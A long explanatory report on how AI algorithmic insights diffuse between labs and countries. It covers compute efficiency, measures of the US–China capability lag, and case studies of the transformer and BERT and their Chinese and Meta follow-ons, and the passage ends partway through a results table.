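# How algorithmic ideas spread between AI labs and countries

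## What an algorithmic insight is and what a follower needs in order to use one

In artificial intelligence (AI), an algorithmic idea is a method for building, training or running a model, such as a new network design, a way of cleaning the training text, or a way to produce each answer with less computation. When one company finds a better method, its competitors at home and abroad usually end up using it too. They may learn of it from published papers, rumours, a rival's product or a newly hired researcher, or discover it through their own experiments. How fast methods spread affects how long a company or country can hold a technical lead.

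### How developers train a language model

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight or parameter, and a large model has billions of them. The network predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Nearly all large language models use the same network design, the transformer, which Google published in 2017.

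Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model learns from billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, developers refine the base model through further training on chosen examples or through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The rewards can be based on people's judgements or, in mathematics and programming, on whether the answer is correct. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question. Earlier progress came largely from bigger pretraining runs. Since the start of 2025, more of it has come from post-training and from "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

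All of this uses compute, which engineers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Pretraining compute, C, is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Pretraining a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. According to *Trends in AI* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

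### What a better method saves

Suppose a lab has 10²⁵ FLOP to use, and its researchers find a technique that halves the compute needed for any level of performance. A model that used to need 10²⁵ FLOP now needs 5 × 10²⁴. If the lab still uses all 10²⁵ FLOP, it gets a model that would have needed 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP under the old method. That larger figure is the lab's effective compute, which is its actual compute multiplied by the efficiency gain.

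Once the technique reaches a smaller lab with only 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, that lab can train the model that was out of its reach before. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) calls this an access effect, meaning that more developers can reach a given level of capability. There is also a performance effect, in which every developer, including the leader, gets a better model for the same money.

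Measuring the yearly gain is hard. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error L from its size and its data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that no amount of training removes, and A, B, α and β are constants. They added progress over time to this equation by letting each parameter and each token count for more the later a model appeared. In their best fit, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months), which is a nearly threefold reduction each year.

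The formula assumes that efficiency depends only on the date, as if every lab had the same methods at the same moment. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho concedes that models of this kind, including Ho's own, are wrong about this, and that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. Ho's best guess for all training is nevertheless higher, about tenfold a year, with a range of 2 to 50. Much of that may come from better data rather than better algorithms in the narrow sense.

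A method can also be worth more to a big lab than to a small one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small transformers alongside LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Most of the other improvements they tested saved little, and about the same at every size. When they projected their results to the training budgets of 2023, the move to the transformer and a corrected rule for dividing compute between model size and training text together made up 88 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

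The projection extrapolates far beyond the experiments, whose largest transformer had 29 million parameters, so the exact share is not very reliable. But if the direction is right, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would benefit less from the same idea, even after learning it.

### What counts as an algorithmic insight

The most careful definition of an algorithmic insight comes from *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), published by RAND, a US non-profit research organisation. It defines the term as "novel techniques, methods, or design know-how" that materially improve an AI system's efficiency, performance or other desirable features. The definition covers both the concept and its working implementation. It excludes chips, raw datasets and trained weights, although a method for cleaning data counts. It also excludes general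 knowledge that is already public, such as the standard procedure for adjusting weights. That last exclusion suits a study of how to guard secrets, but the examples in RAND's appendix, including the transformer, come from published papers, and a history of how ideas spread has to include those.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort insights by the stage at which a developer applies them. Pretraining insights include network designs, training algorithms, scaling laws and ways of curating data. They have brought large and durable gains, and many people on a research team often need to know them. Post-training insights, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), can sharply raise a base model's abilities at low cost. Inference insights make a trained model faster, cheaper or better at answering, for instance by storing its weights at lower numerical precision. *The Price of Progress*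 (2025) estimates that better algorithms cut running costs about threefold a year, excluding the effects of falling hardware prices and competition between sellers.

The classes overlap. The RAND report lists mixture-of-experts and distillation as both pretraining and inference insights. Mixture-of-experts splits a network into many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another.

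How easily an insight gets out depends on its size, how many people have access to it, the medium that holds it and its observability. A person can carry a small idea in their head, such as a new prompt format that takes a few sentences to explain, but a custom training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code. The more employees need an insight for their work, the more of them can pass it on. The medium could be source code, a design document, the weights, a slide for executives or only a researcher's memory. Observability is how much an outsider can infer from a system's behaviour, speed or benchmark results. The concept of a reasoning model was plain to anyone who used one, but a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace.

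RAND's other two properties, transferability and shelf life, affect how valuable an insight is to others. A transferable technique works across model families, chips and tasks. An insight's shelf life ends when a better technique replaces it or another lab makes the same discovery, which can take weeks or years.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between how valuable an insight is and how much information it takes to convey, so the most valuable insights are not necessarily the hardest to steal. The transformer's central attention mechanism is compact enough to leak in a conversation at a party. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has spoken of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", as reported in Mezha's *Anthropic asks the US government to protect American AI companies*.

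### From hearing of an idea to using it

Even when a technique fits in a few lines of code, a follower has to learn that it works, learn how it works, make it work at scale, and have the compute to use it. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) describe much the same sequence, in which a frontier lab jumps ahead and other labs then identify the advance, reverse-engineer it and replicate it in their own models.

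Merely knowing that something can be done helps a follower a good deal. Labs spend research money on many approaches that fail, and a lab can learn from a rival's success which approach to fund. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon ran after Roger Bannister did.

Learning how a technique works can take longer, but incomplete information is often enough. Epoch AI recounts that after Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting protein shapes, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, although DeepMind had made little public.

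The hard part for a follower is making an insight work at scale, which requires finding the settings under which the method works in a full-size model. Part of that skill is tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and papers do not fully convey. The rest comes from experiments. The Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that borrowing ideas has not removed the need for this work. DeepSeek, another Chinese lab, reported $5.6 million in compute for the final training run of its V3 model, excluding all earlier research and testing.

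A follower also needs compute to use an insight. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen training recipe is useful only to an actor with the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, though a thief without them could sell it to someone better equipped. Even a lab that understood everything on the day of a rival's release would need a new training run. Epoch AI assumes this would take three months, during which the leader continues to advance.

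The routes by which ideas spread take a follower different distances along this path:

| Route | Learning that it works | Learning how it works | Making it work at scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers | Yes | Yes, as far as the paper goes into detail | In part |
| Rumours and leaks | Yes, if the follower believes them | Sometimes, in outline | Rarely |
| Released products | Yes, with a demonstration | Only what users can observe | No |
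| Independent rediscovery | Through the lab's own research | Through the lab's own research | Through the lab's own research |
| Staff who change employers | Yes | Yes, for the work they knew | Yes, more than any document |
| Open weights | Yes | The design, but little of the training | In part, as a working model to build on |
| Model outputs | Yes | Little | In part, as training data |

None of these routes supplies chips, but the spread of techniques that save compute slightly reduces the number of chips a follower needs.

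### The spread of an idea and the spread of a model

Finished models also spread, but obtaining one has different consequences from obtaining an idea. Someone who obtains a model's weights can run the model the same day without doing any research. An idea doesn't provide a model to run, but the recipient can apply it to every model they train from then on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a rival learning RLHF's core techniques before publication, which would have let it make each of its later models much more usable.

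OpenAI introduced the language model GPT-3 in 2020. Until May 2022, other developers mostly got the weights of a comparable model by building one in their own research, according to *Drivers of large language model diffusion*. Then Meta released OPT-175B, a model of the same size, and it became more common to get a replica that someone else had trained and published. Anyone who did this had roughly GPT-3's abilities without learning how to train such a model.

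Algorithmic insights are not fully separate from the models built with them. A follower can learn some of a leader's methods from its model's weights. It can also gain abilities by training on the model's outputs, without learning the technique that first produced them, so a lab may match a rival's test scores before it has mastered the rival's method. A lab may also know a method for years without having a competitive model.

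### Why governments care

A government can restrict chip exports, and US controls do hamper Chinese AI companies, but it cannot control in the same way a technique that one researcher can explain to another in a conversation. To the extent that a country leads because of its methods, its lead lasts only until researchers elsewhere have them too.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues combine a threefold yearly gain from algorithms with fivefold yearly growth in training compute, which makes effective compute grow about fifteenfold a year. At those rates, a country with no growth in compute could still triple its effective compute each year by keeping up with new methods. The real gain would probably be smaller if Gundlach and colleagues are right that the most important methods deliver their full benefit only at large scale. RAND's researchers also worry about cheap post-training and inference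 techniques, because small teams could use them to strengthen models that anyone can download. They add that it is highly contested whether the wide spread of general improvements is good or bad for society.

Recent events have made the question more pressing in Washington. In May 2026 Amodei said that China was six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese lab Moonshot released a model that, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), rivalled the best from Anthropic and OpenAI on key benchmarks. The two claims are not directly comparable, since general benchmarks are a poor measure of skill at cyberattacks. The release also does not show how much Moonshot owed to American ideas, to its own research and to the chips it could get.

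## How the delay between leaders and followers is measured

A follower can lag behind a leader in capability or in method. The capability lag is the time between a leader's model reaching a level of performance and a follower's model reaching it. The method lag is the time between a leader first using a technique and a follower using it in a working model. Most published figures are capability lags, because anyone with test scores and release dates can estimate them. A method lag would show more directly how fast ideas spread, but calculating it requires dates that labs seldom disclose.

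### Putting models on one scale

To measure a capability lag, researchers start with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Models from different years have often not been tested on the same benchmarks, because one that separated strong models from weak ones in 2023 may be too easy to do so in 2026. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) addresses this problem by combining many benchmarks into a single scale.

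The index uses item response theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists developed for exams. The pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains the idea. Every model has a capability, C, and every benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. In the usual logistic form, the model's expected score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

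A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. The slope sets how sharply scores rise around that point. Epoch fits all these numbers at once to match the known scores as closely as possible, so a model can have an ECI without having taken every test. On this scale OpenAI's GPT-4 of March 2023 scores about 126, its reasoning model o3 about 147 and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, about 158.

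### From scores to months

Epoch AI calculates China's lag behind the United States for each day by taking the score of the best Chinese model so far and finding the last date on which the leading US model scored no higher. Scores within one point count as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from 4 to 14 months. It peaked in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed the March 2023 version of GPT-4. Until then, the measured lag had grown by one day every day, regardless of what Chinese researchers were learning.

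The count is sensitive to small changes in the scores. In the data behind that analysis, DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model from December 2025, was about two points below o3, and no Chinese model had yet passed o3. In Epoch AI's later table the two models are less than a point apart, so under the one-point rule DeepSeek-V3.2 matched o3 on the day it was released. The gap changed because Epoch refitted the index with more test results, while the models themselves stayed the same.

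Epoch also compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open model was on average four months behind. An analysis from October 2025 had found a three-month lag for the period since January 2023. Although nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights, the four-month figure doesn't show that China has almost halved its seven-month lag. The two figures cover different periods, some open models are American (Meta's Llama, for instance), and Epoch used a more lenient rule for deciding that an open model had caught up. It resampled the benchmark results many times, refitted the index each time, and counted the open model as level with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the average lag is six months.

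The measured lag depends heavily on the rule used. Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6 was released on 20 April 2026 and has an ECI of 151.6. The US frontier passed that level on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro with a score of 153.5, so on a strict comparison Kimi K2.6 was five months behind. But the uncertainty in each score is larger than the gap of about two points between them. If the lenient test treats Kimi K2.6 as level with both Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's slightly better GPT-5.2, the first US models ahead of it are those released on 5 February 2026, and the lag falls to about eleven weeks.

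A quicker way to estimate the lag is to divide the gap in scores by the rate at which scores rise. Between January and May 2026, the average gap between the best open and closed models was 8 points (90 per cent confidence interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The best score has been rising by 14 to 15 points a year, so an 8-point gap is a lag of between six and seven months. Epoch's day-by-day count gives four months for the same models and dates.

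Most of the disagreement comes from the 5 per cent rule, since Epoch's stricter version gives six months. The rest presumably arises because the frontier rises in jumps as new models are released, while division assumes a straight line. A follower's score can fall just above or below one of these jumps. Four months is therefore best read as a low estimate. Epoch gives two further reasons to think so. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and leading labs do not always release their best models.

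All these figures measure the delay backwards, as the time since the leader was at the follower's present level. As scaling01 points out, readers may instead want to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. The two times are equal only if both sides improve at the same steady rate. On scaling01's trend lines, Chinese models were about six months behind in July 2026 by the backward measure. The same trend lines project that Chinese models will match Anthropic's April 2026 model, Mythos Preview, eleven months after its release. The eleven-month figure is a forecast based on an estimated score for Mythos Preview.

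### How the choice of tests changes the lag

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the US frontier. CAISI's statistical method is similar to Epoch's but simpler. It uses results on individual tasks, and the chance that a model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is the logistic function of θ − δ, with no separate slope. CAISI weights cyber skills, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics equally, then fits trend lines to each country's best models.

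DeepSeek's own results suggested a much shorter lag. On the benchmarks in its technical report, V4 was about as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then two months old, but on CAISI's benchmarks it was about as good as GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 scored 96 or 97 per cent on three sets of competition mathematics problems. But it scored 44 per cent against GPT-5.5's 78 on PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, and 46 against 79 on a mostly private set of abstract puzzles.

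CAISI's estimate looks like the better one. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it could not have picked the ones DeepSeek did badly on. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's reported scores to check that it was running the model correctly.

The estimates for Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, are even further apart. K3 beat Anthropic's seven-week-old Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results. scaling01 calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, which weights coding and agent tasks heavily, and 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI, although scaling01 had to compute K3's ECI score from early results. K3 was weak in advanced mathematics, where it still trailed a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

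K3's weakness in cyberattacks was more striking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, used ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model tries to write working attacks for 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32.2 per cent, while the top US models, which the institutes did not name, averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). K3 never ran its own code on the target, whereas the US models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and the best US models reached step 28.5.

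The institutes called these results preliminary. K3's overall cyber rating is based on ExploitBench alone, so its margin of error is wide. The evaluators also switched off the US models' safeguards, which would block some of this work in the public versions.

A follower can score far below the leader on a benchmark and still be only months behind, if the leader has just made a large advance. GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese lab Zhipu, scored 24 per cent on ExploitBench, 44 percentage points below the leader. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that in June 2026 GLM-5.2 was about as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February, on short cyber tasks, and about as good as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on long simulated attacks. That is a lag of four to seven months, compared with the six to ten the institute had measured for earlier open models. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had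 made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that the institute had ever seen.

The opposite mistake is to read a small percentage gap in scores as a short lag. The 2026 edition of Stanford University's AI Index reported a gap of 2.7 per cent between the scores of the best US and Chinese models. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6 per cent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous twelve months. By October, the state-owned newspaper China Daily reported a gap of about 3 per cent, again the lowest on record, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

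Converting a percentage gap in test scores into months requires knowing how fast scores were rising. The gap also shrinks as models approach the maximum score. On one set of science questions in CAISI's evaluation, GPT-5.5 scored 96 per cent and DeepSeek V4 scored 90, a difference of six points, but DeepSeek V4 got two and a half times as many questions wrong.

Two months after the China Daily article, the gap looked very different on another index. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, reported that the best Chinese model had been 4 points behind the best US one on the Artificial Analysis index in January 2026 and was 18 points behind on 8 December. Part of the widening was real, because the top US score had risen by seven points in a little over a month and the top Chinese score by only one. But Artificial Analysis had also changed its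 index during the year and now gave 60 per cent of the weight to questions that are not public. The wider gap therefore does not mean that Chinese researchers knew fewer methods in December than in January.

### Timing a method

To measure a method lag, a researcher needs the dates when the leader and the follower first used the technique. Usually only the companies themselves know these dates. Researchers have therefore worked mainly from published papers, and their studies describe a time when the leading labs published more than they do now.

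In 2022 Ben Cottier, then working with the think tank Rethink Priorities, traced how other developers came to build models like OpenAI's GPT-3. OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020. Seven months later, the British lab DeepMind had trained Gopher, very probably the first language model to outperform GPT-3. Meta published OPT-175B, a deliberate attempt to replicate GPT-3, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. Cottier later commented that OPT-175B probably should not count as a successful replication, in which case the delay before GPT-3 was replicated is longer than 23 months.

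Little of that time went into building the model. Meta's project took an estimated 78 days, including 33 of training. Before that, Meta had to decide that a copy was worth making. Meanwhile, other developers had released software for training very large models, and chips had become more efficient. As a result of the better chips, the final training run cost an estimated $1.7 million, compared with $12 million for the original. DeepMind was faster partly because it was already working on larger language models when the GPT-3 paper came out. Cottier concluded that whether a result gets attention matters as much as whether it is public.

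The lag also depends on which events are chosen as its start and end. OpenAI had probably finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, and counting from then increases DeepMind's lag from 7 months to 14. DeepMind did not describe Gopher in public until December 2021, so comparing the dates of the two papers gives a lag of 19 months. It is also debatable whether this was a method lag, because GPT-3 closely resembled its predecessor and other labs mainly learned from it that making such a model much bigger was worth the money.

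Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023), in *Who is leading in AI?*, listed 26 techniques that had come at least partly from companies, including the transformer, mixture-of-experts and reinforcement learning from human feedback. They checked which of these appeared in the ten largest language models with public documentation as of June 2023. Three of the ten were Chinese: Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan, Huawei's PanGu-Σ and Inspur's Yuan 1.0.

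| Company where the innovation began | Innovations | Adoptions in the ten models | Adoptions per innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (without DeepMind) | 14 | 55 | 3.9 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 19 | 3.8 |
| Meta | 3 | 13 | 4.3 |

Google's ideas were the most widely used because there were more of them. A typical innovation from any of the three companies ended up in about four of the ten models. This is good evidence that techniques spread between companies and countries while labs were publishing. Cottier and colleagues counted adoptions but did not time them, so their results don't show how long the spread took. They urge particular caution with this part of their work because the choice of innovations and models was somewhat arbitrary and papers do not always disclose which techniques a lab used. Too little was public about GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 to include them, though these models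 would matter most for testing whether secrecy slows the spread.

A much larger study covers the movement of methods between countries. Yao, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *AI Marker-based Large-scale AI Literature Mining*, collected 122,446 AI papers from 2005 to 2019 and trained a program to find the names of methods in them. They traced 5,118 methods back to the papers that introduced them. For each pair of countries they then computed how much country B had taken up the methods of country A:

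propagation from A to B = Σ (E + 0.5 × M)

The sum runs over all of A's methods. E is the number of papers from B that cite the method in their experiments, and M is the number that cite it in the section describing their own approach.

Between 2005 and 2009, methods spread mainly from the United States, France and the United Kingdom, and few came from China. By 2015 to 2019, the flow from China to the United States was the fourth largest between any two countries, while France had dropped out of the top ten. Ideas were moving in both directions well before DeepSeek became famous. But the formula does not adjust for how many papers a country publishes, so some of China's rise may only reflect its growing output.

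Yao and colleagues also found that new methods were spreading faster. They counted the datasets on which researchers tried each method in the year it was published and the two years after, and the average rose over the study period. They suggest that online preprints helped. But the study's dates are rough. It dates the transformer to 2018, a year after Google published it, and most of the lags that governments now argue about are shorter than a year.

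### Why a capability lag is a poor guide to a method lag

Suppose a follower learns each of the leader's methods on the day it is invented but has only a tenth of the leader's compute. Its method lag is zero. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year for both labs, as in RAND's estimate, the follower needs log 10 / log 15 = 0.85 years to reach the leader's current effective compute. It would appear to be about ten months behind, entirely because it has less compute.

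The error can also go the other way. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5, and scored within two points of it on the ECI. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained it with about an eleventh of GPT-5's compute, although the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. If better methods cut the compute needed threefold a year, six months of progress would have saved Moonshot a little over 40 per cent, but Epoch AI's estimate implies a saving of more than 90 per cent. The lag would be the same under several explanations. The compute estimate may be wrong, or Moonshot may have found better methods than OpenAI had used. Moonshot may also have tuned its model to the public benchmarks or trained it on the outputs of US models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests training on such outputs as a reason for the uneven results of Moonshot's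 next big model.

Measuring a capability lag by public release dates can also make a follower look closer to the leader than it is, because it leaves out delays before release. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, and the techniques behind it must be older still. As scaling01 notes, US labs also test their models for safety more thoroughly than Chinese labs do, which could delay their releases by about a month.

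Ahmed (November 2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind their competitors. Ahmed named export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese labs. Both could lengthen the capability lag even if Chinese researchers kept learning new methods as quickly as before.

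## Full publication: the transformer and BERT

The transformer and BERT, a method for training transformers, are two of the most influential ideas in language modelling. Google published the transformer in June 2017 and BERT in October 2018. Both papers came with working code, and BERT also came with trained weights. Most of the groups that built on them also published their work, so the date of each step is on record. Within a year of BERT's publication, Meta, Baidu, Huawei and two Chinese universities had released models based on it, some of which beat it on standard tests.

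### How self-attention works

Before 2017 the best translation systems were mostly recurrent networks, such as LSTMs. A recurrent network's state after the tenth token depends on its state after the ninth, so a computer has to calculate the states in order. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) replaced recurrence with self-attention, in which the network compares all the tokens in a text with each other directly.

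For each token the network computes three lists of numbers, or vectors. Roughly speaking, the query describes what information would help to interpret the token, the key describes what kind of information the token can supply to others, and the value is that information. The network combines them like this:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Q, K and V are tables of queries, keys and values, with one row per token, and d_k is the length of each key. The product QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of tokens, which is high when one token's query matches the other's key. Dividing by √d_k stops the scores from getting so large that training slows down. Softmax turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and multiplying by V gives each token a weighted average of the values.

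In an example with made-up scores, the query for "itself" in "dog hurt itself" might score 16 against the key for "dog", 0 against "hurt" and 8 against "itself". In the original model d_k is 64, so the divisor is 8 and the scores become 2, 0 and 1. Softmax raises e to each of these powers, which gives 7.39, 1 and 2.72, and divides each result by the total. The weights are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, so the new vector for "itself" takes about two thirds of its content from "dog". The model learns such links during training, which adjusts the parameters that produce the queries, keys and values. Each layer of the original model does the whole calculation eight times with different parameters, so it can pick up several kinds of relation at once.

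Self-attention suits graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most labs train their models, because GPUs are good at doing many multiplications at the same time. A self-attention layer can compute the results for all tokens in parallel, so it needs a fixed number of sequential steps however long the text is, while a recurrent layer needs n sequential steps for a text of n tokens.

For short texts, self-attention also takes less total work than recurrence. The work in a self-attention layer grows as n²d, where n is the number of tokens and d is the length of the vector for each token. In a recurrent layer, it grows as nd². With 50 tokens and vectors of length 512, self-attention takes roughly a tenth of the work. But doubling the length of a text quadruples the work in a self-attention layer.

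Vaswani and colleagues tested the design on translation. Their larger model scored 28.4 for English to German on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. This was more than two points above the previous best. Training took three and a half days on one machine with eight GPUs, or about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Google's previous system, which combined several recurrent networks, had scored 26.3 using about eight times as much compute.

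The paper also gave the size of every layer, the exact learning rate schedule, and the scores of more than a dozen variants, many of them worse than the base model, so other labs could skip those experiments.

### BERT and what came with it

The original transformer has an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. In the encoder, each token can draw on the tokens before and after it, while in the decoder it can draw only on earlier ones. OpenAI's first GPT model, from June 2018, used only left-to-right attention. OpenAI pretrained it to predict the next word in a large collection of books, then fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on labelled examples of a particular task.

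Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) argued in *BERT* that reading in one direction was a handicap for tasks such as finding the answer to a question in a passage. But a model that sees both sides of every word can't learn by ordinary prediction, because after a few layers information about each word reaches the position where the model has to predict it. So they hid some of the words. The training program picked 15 per cent of the tokens at random, and the model had to predict the original tokens from the text around them.

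If the program picks "hairy" in "my dog is hairy", it replaces the word with a special mask symbol 80 per cent of the time, replaces it with a random word such as "apple" 10 per cent of the time, and leaves it unchanged the remaining 10 per cent. This mixture helps with the mismatch between training and later use, when the mask symbol never appears. BERT was also trained on next sentence prediction, in which the model predicts whether two passages followed each other in the source.

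Devlin and colleagues tested the main idea by training a left-to-right model of the same size on the same data. That model scored 77.5 on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, while the masked version scored 86.5. On GLUE, a collection of nine English tests with a public leaderboard, the larger BERT scored 80.5, compared with 72.8 for GPT.

Google released BERT's code, its trained weights and the script that turns raw text into training examples. *Open Sourcing BERT* (Devlin and Chang, 2018) announced the release on 2 November 2018. Google also released a Chinese model, in a file dated 3 November. Hugging Face's model card, *Bert-base-chinese*, lists it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify the model and sell what they build with it. Developers in China could therefore use a working Chinese BERT within weeks of the paper.

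### The chain of uptake

| Model | Developer | First public | Built on | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | OpenAI | June 2018 | Transformer | 12 months |
| BERT | Google | October 2018 | Transformer and GPT | 4 months after GPT |
| ERNIE | Baidu | March 2019 | BERT | 5 months |
| ERNIE | Tsinghua University and Huawei | May 2019 | BERT | 7 months |
| BERT-wwm | Harbin Institute of Technology and iFLYTEK | June 2019 | BERT | 8 months |
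| RoBERTa | Meta (then Facebook) | July 2019 | BERT | 9 months |
| NEZHA | Huawei | September 2019 | BERT | 11 months |

These delays are measured from one publication to the next, so they leave out the time Google had the methods before publishing and include the time followers spent writing up their results. The write-up time can be long. The Tsinghua paper, *ERNIE*, appeared in May, but Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019) mention in a footnote that they had submitted it to a conference with a deadline of 4 March. They therefore had a working model less than five months after the BERT paper.

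The table lists Google as a follower because BERT owed a good deal to GPT. Devlin and colleagues deliberately kept BERT close to GPT, and made its smaller version the same size, so that they could compare the two. They benefited from seeing OpenAI apply Google's transformer to a new purpose.

The first step may have taken longest because OpenAI was using the transformer for a new purpose. Vaswani and colleagues had presented it mainly as a way to translate, and OpenAI had to work out that it could serve as a general-purpose language model. The groups that built on BERT already had a method for what they wanted to do.

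### What Baidu copied and what it added

*ERNIE* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) described the first of the Chinese models. The Tsinghua group chose the same name by coincidence, since both groups were following a fashion for names from *Sesame Street*. Baidu's ERNIE had the same dimensions as the smaller BERT, with 12 layers, 12 attention heads and vectors of length 768. Like BERT, it used masked-word training and hid 15 per cent of the basic units.

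Baidu's main addition was to hide whole phrases and names. If the program hides only "Potter" in a sentence about the Harry Potter novels, the model can guess it from "Harry" alone. If it hides both words, the model has to use the rest of the sentence, such as a mention of J. K. Rowling. This matters more in Chinese, because Google's Chinese BERT treated each character as a separate token and most names have several characters. Baidu also trained on its own online encyclopedia, news pages and discussion forum, which supplied 152 million of the 173 million sentences. With the forum posts, the model also had to tell real conversations from fake ones.

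ERNIE beat Google's Chinese BERT by small margins on all five tasks that Baidu tried. On XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows logically from another, ERNIE scored 78.4 per cent and BERT 77.2. On sentiment analysis, they scored 95.4 and 94.3. Baidu's experiments suggest that the new masking accounted for only part of the improvement. With a tenth of the data, hiding phrases and names raised the XNLI score from 76.8 to 77.6, and using all the data raised it by another 0.8 points.

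An outside group could check these results because Baidu had released ERNIE's weights. Cui, Che and colleagues (2019), in *Pre-Training with Whole Word Masking for Chinese BERT*, ran each model ten times on each task. ERNIE again beat BERT on XNLI, by an average of 0.7 points. It scored half a point lower than BERT on a reading test in simplified Chinese, and ten points lower on one in traditional Chinese, apparently because Baidu had left traditional characters out of the model's vocabulary.

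### What Meta copied and what it added

In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) set out to replicate BERT and measure which of its training choices mattered. They concluded that Google had stopped training far too early. They kept BERT's network design and masked-word training, but trained for longer, on more text and in larger batches. They also dropped next sentence prediction and chose new words to hide each time a passage came up, whereas Google had reused a fixed set of masks.

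On 25 July 2019, RoBERTa led the GLUE leaderboard with a score of 88.5. XLNet, a model by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Google, was just below it with 88.4. BERT had scored 80.5 nine months earlier.

The eight-point gap overstates the improvement in the method. Meta entered an ensemble, which combines the answers of several models, while BERT's score came from a single model. Google also considered one of the nine tests faulty and had BERT give the most common answer every time, which scored 65.1. Meta scored 89.0 on that test using a reformatted version of its data. That difference accounts for about 2.7 points of the gap in the average.

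A comparison of single models on MNLI, the largest of the GLUE tests, is fairer:

| Model and training | MNLI accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| BERT (large) | 86.6 |
| RoBERTa, similar text to BERT | 89.0 |
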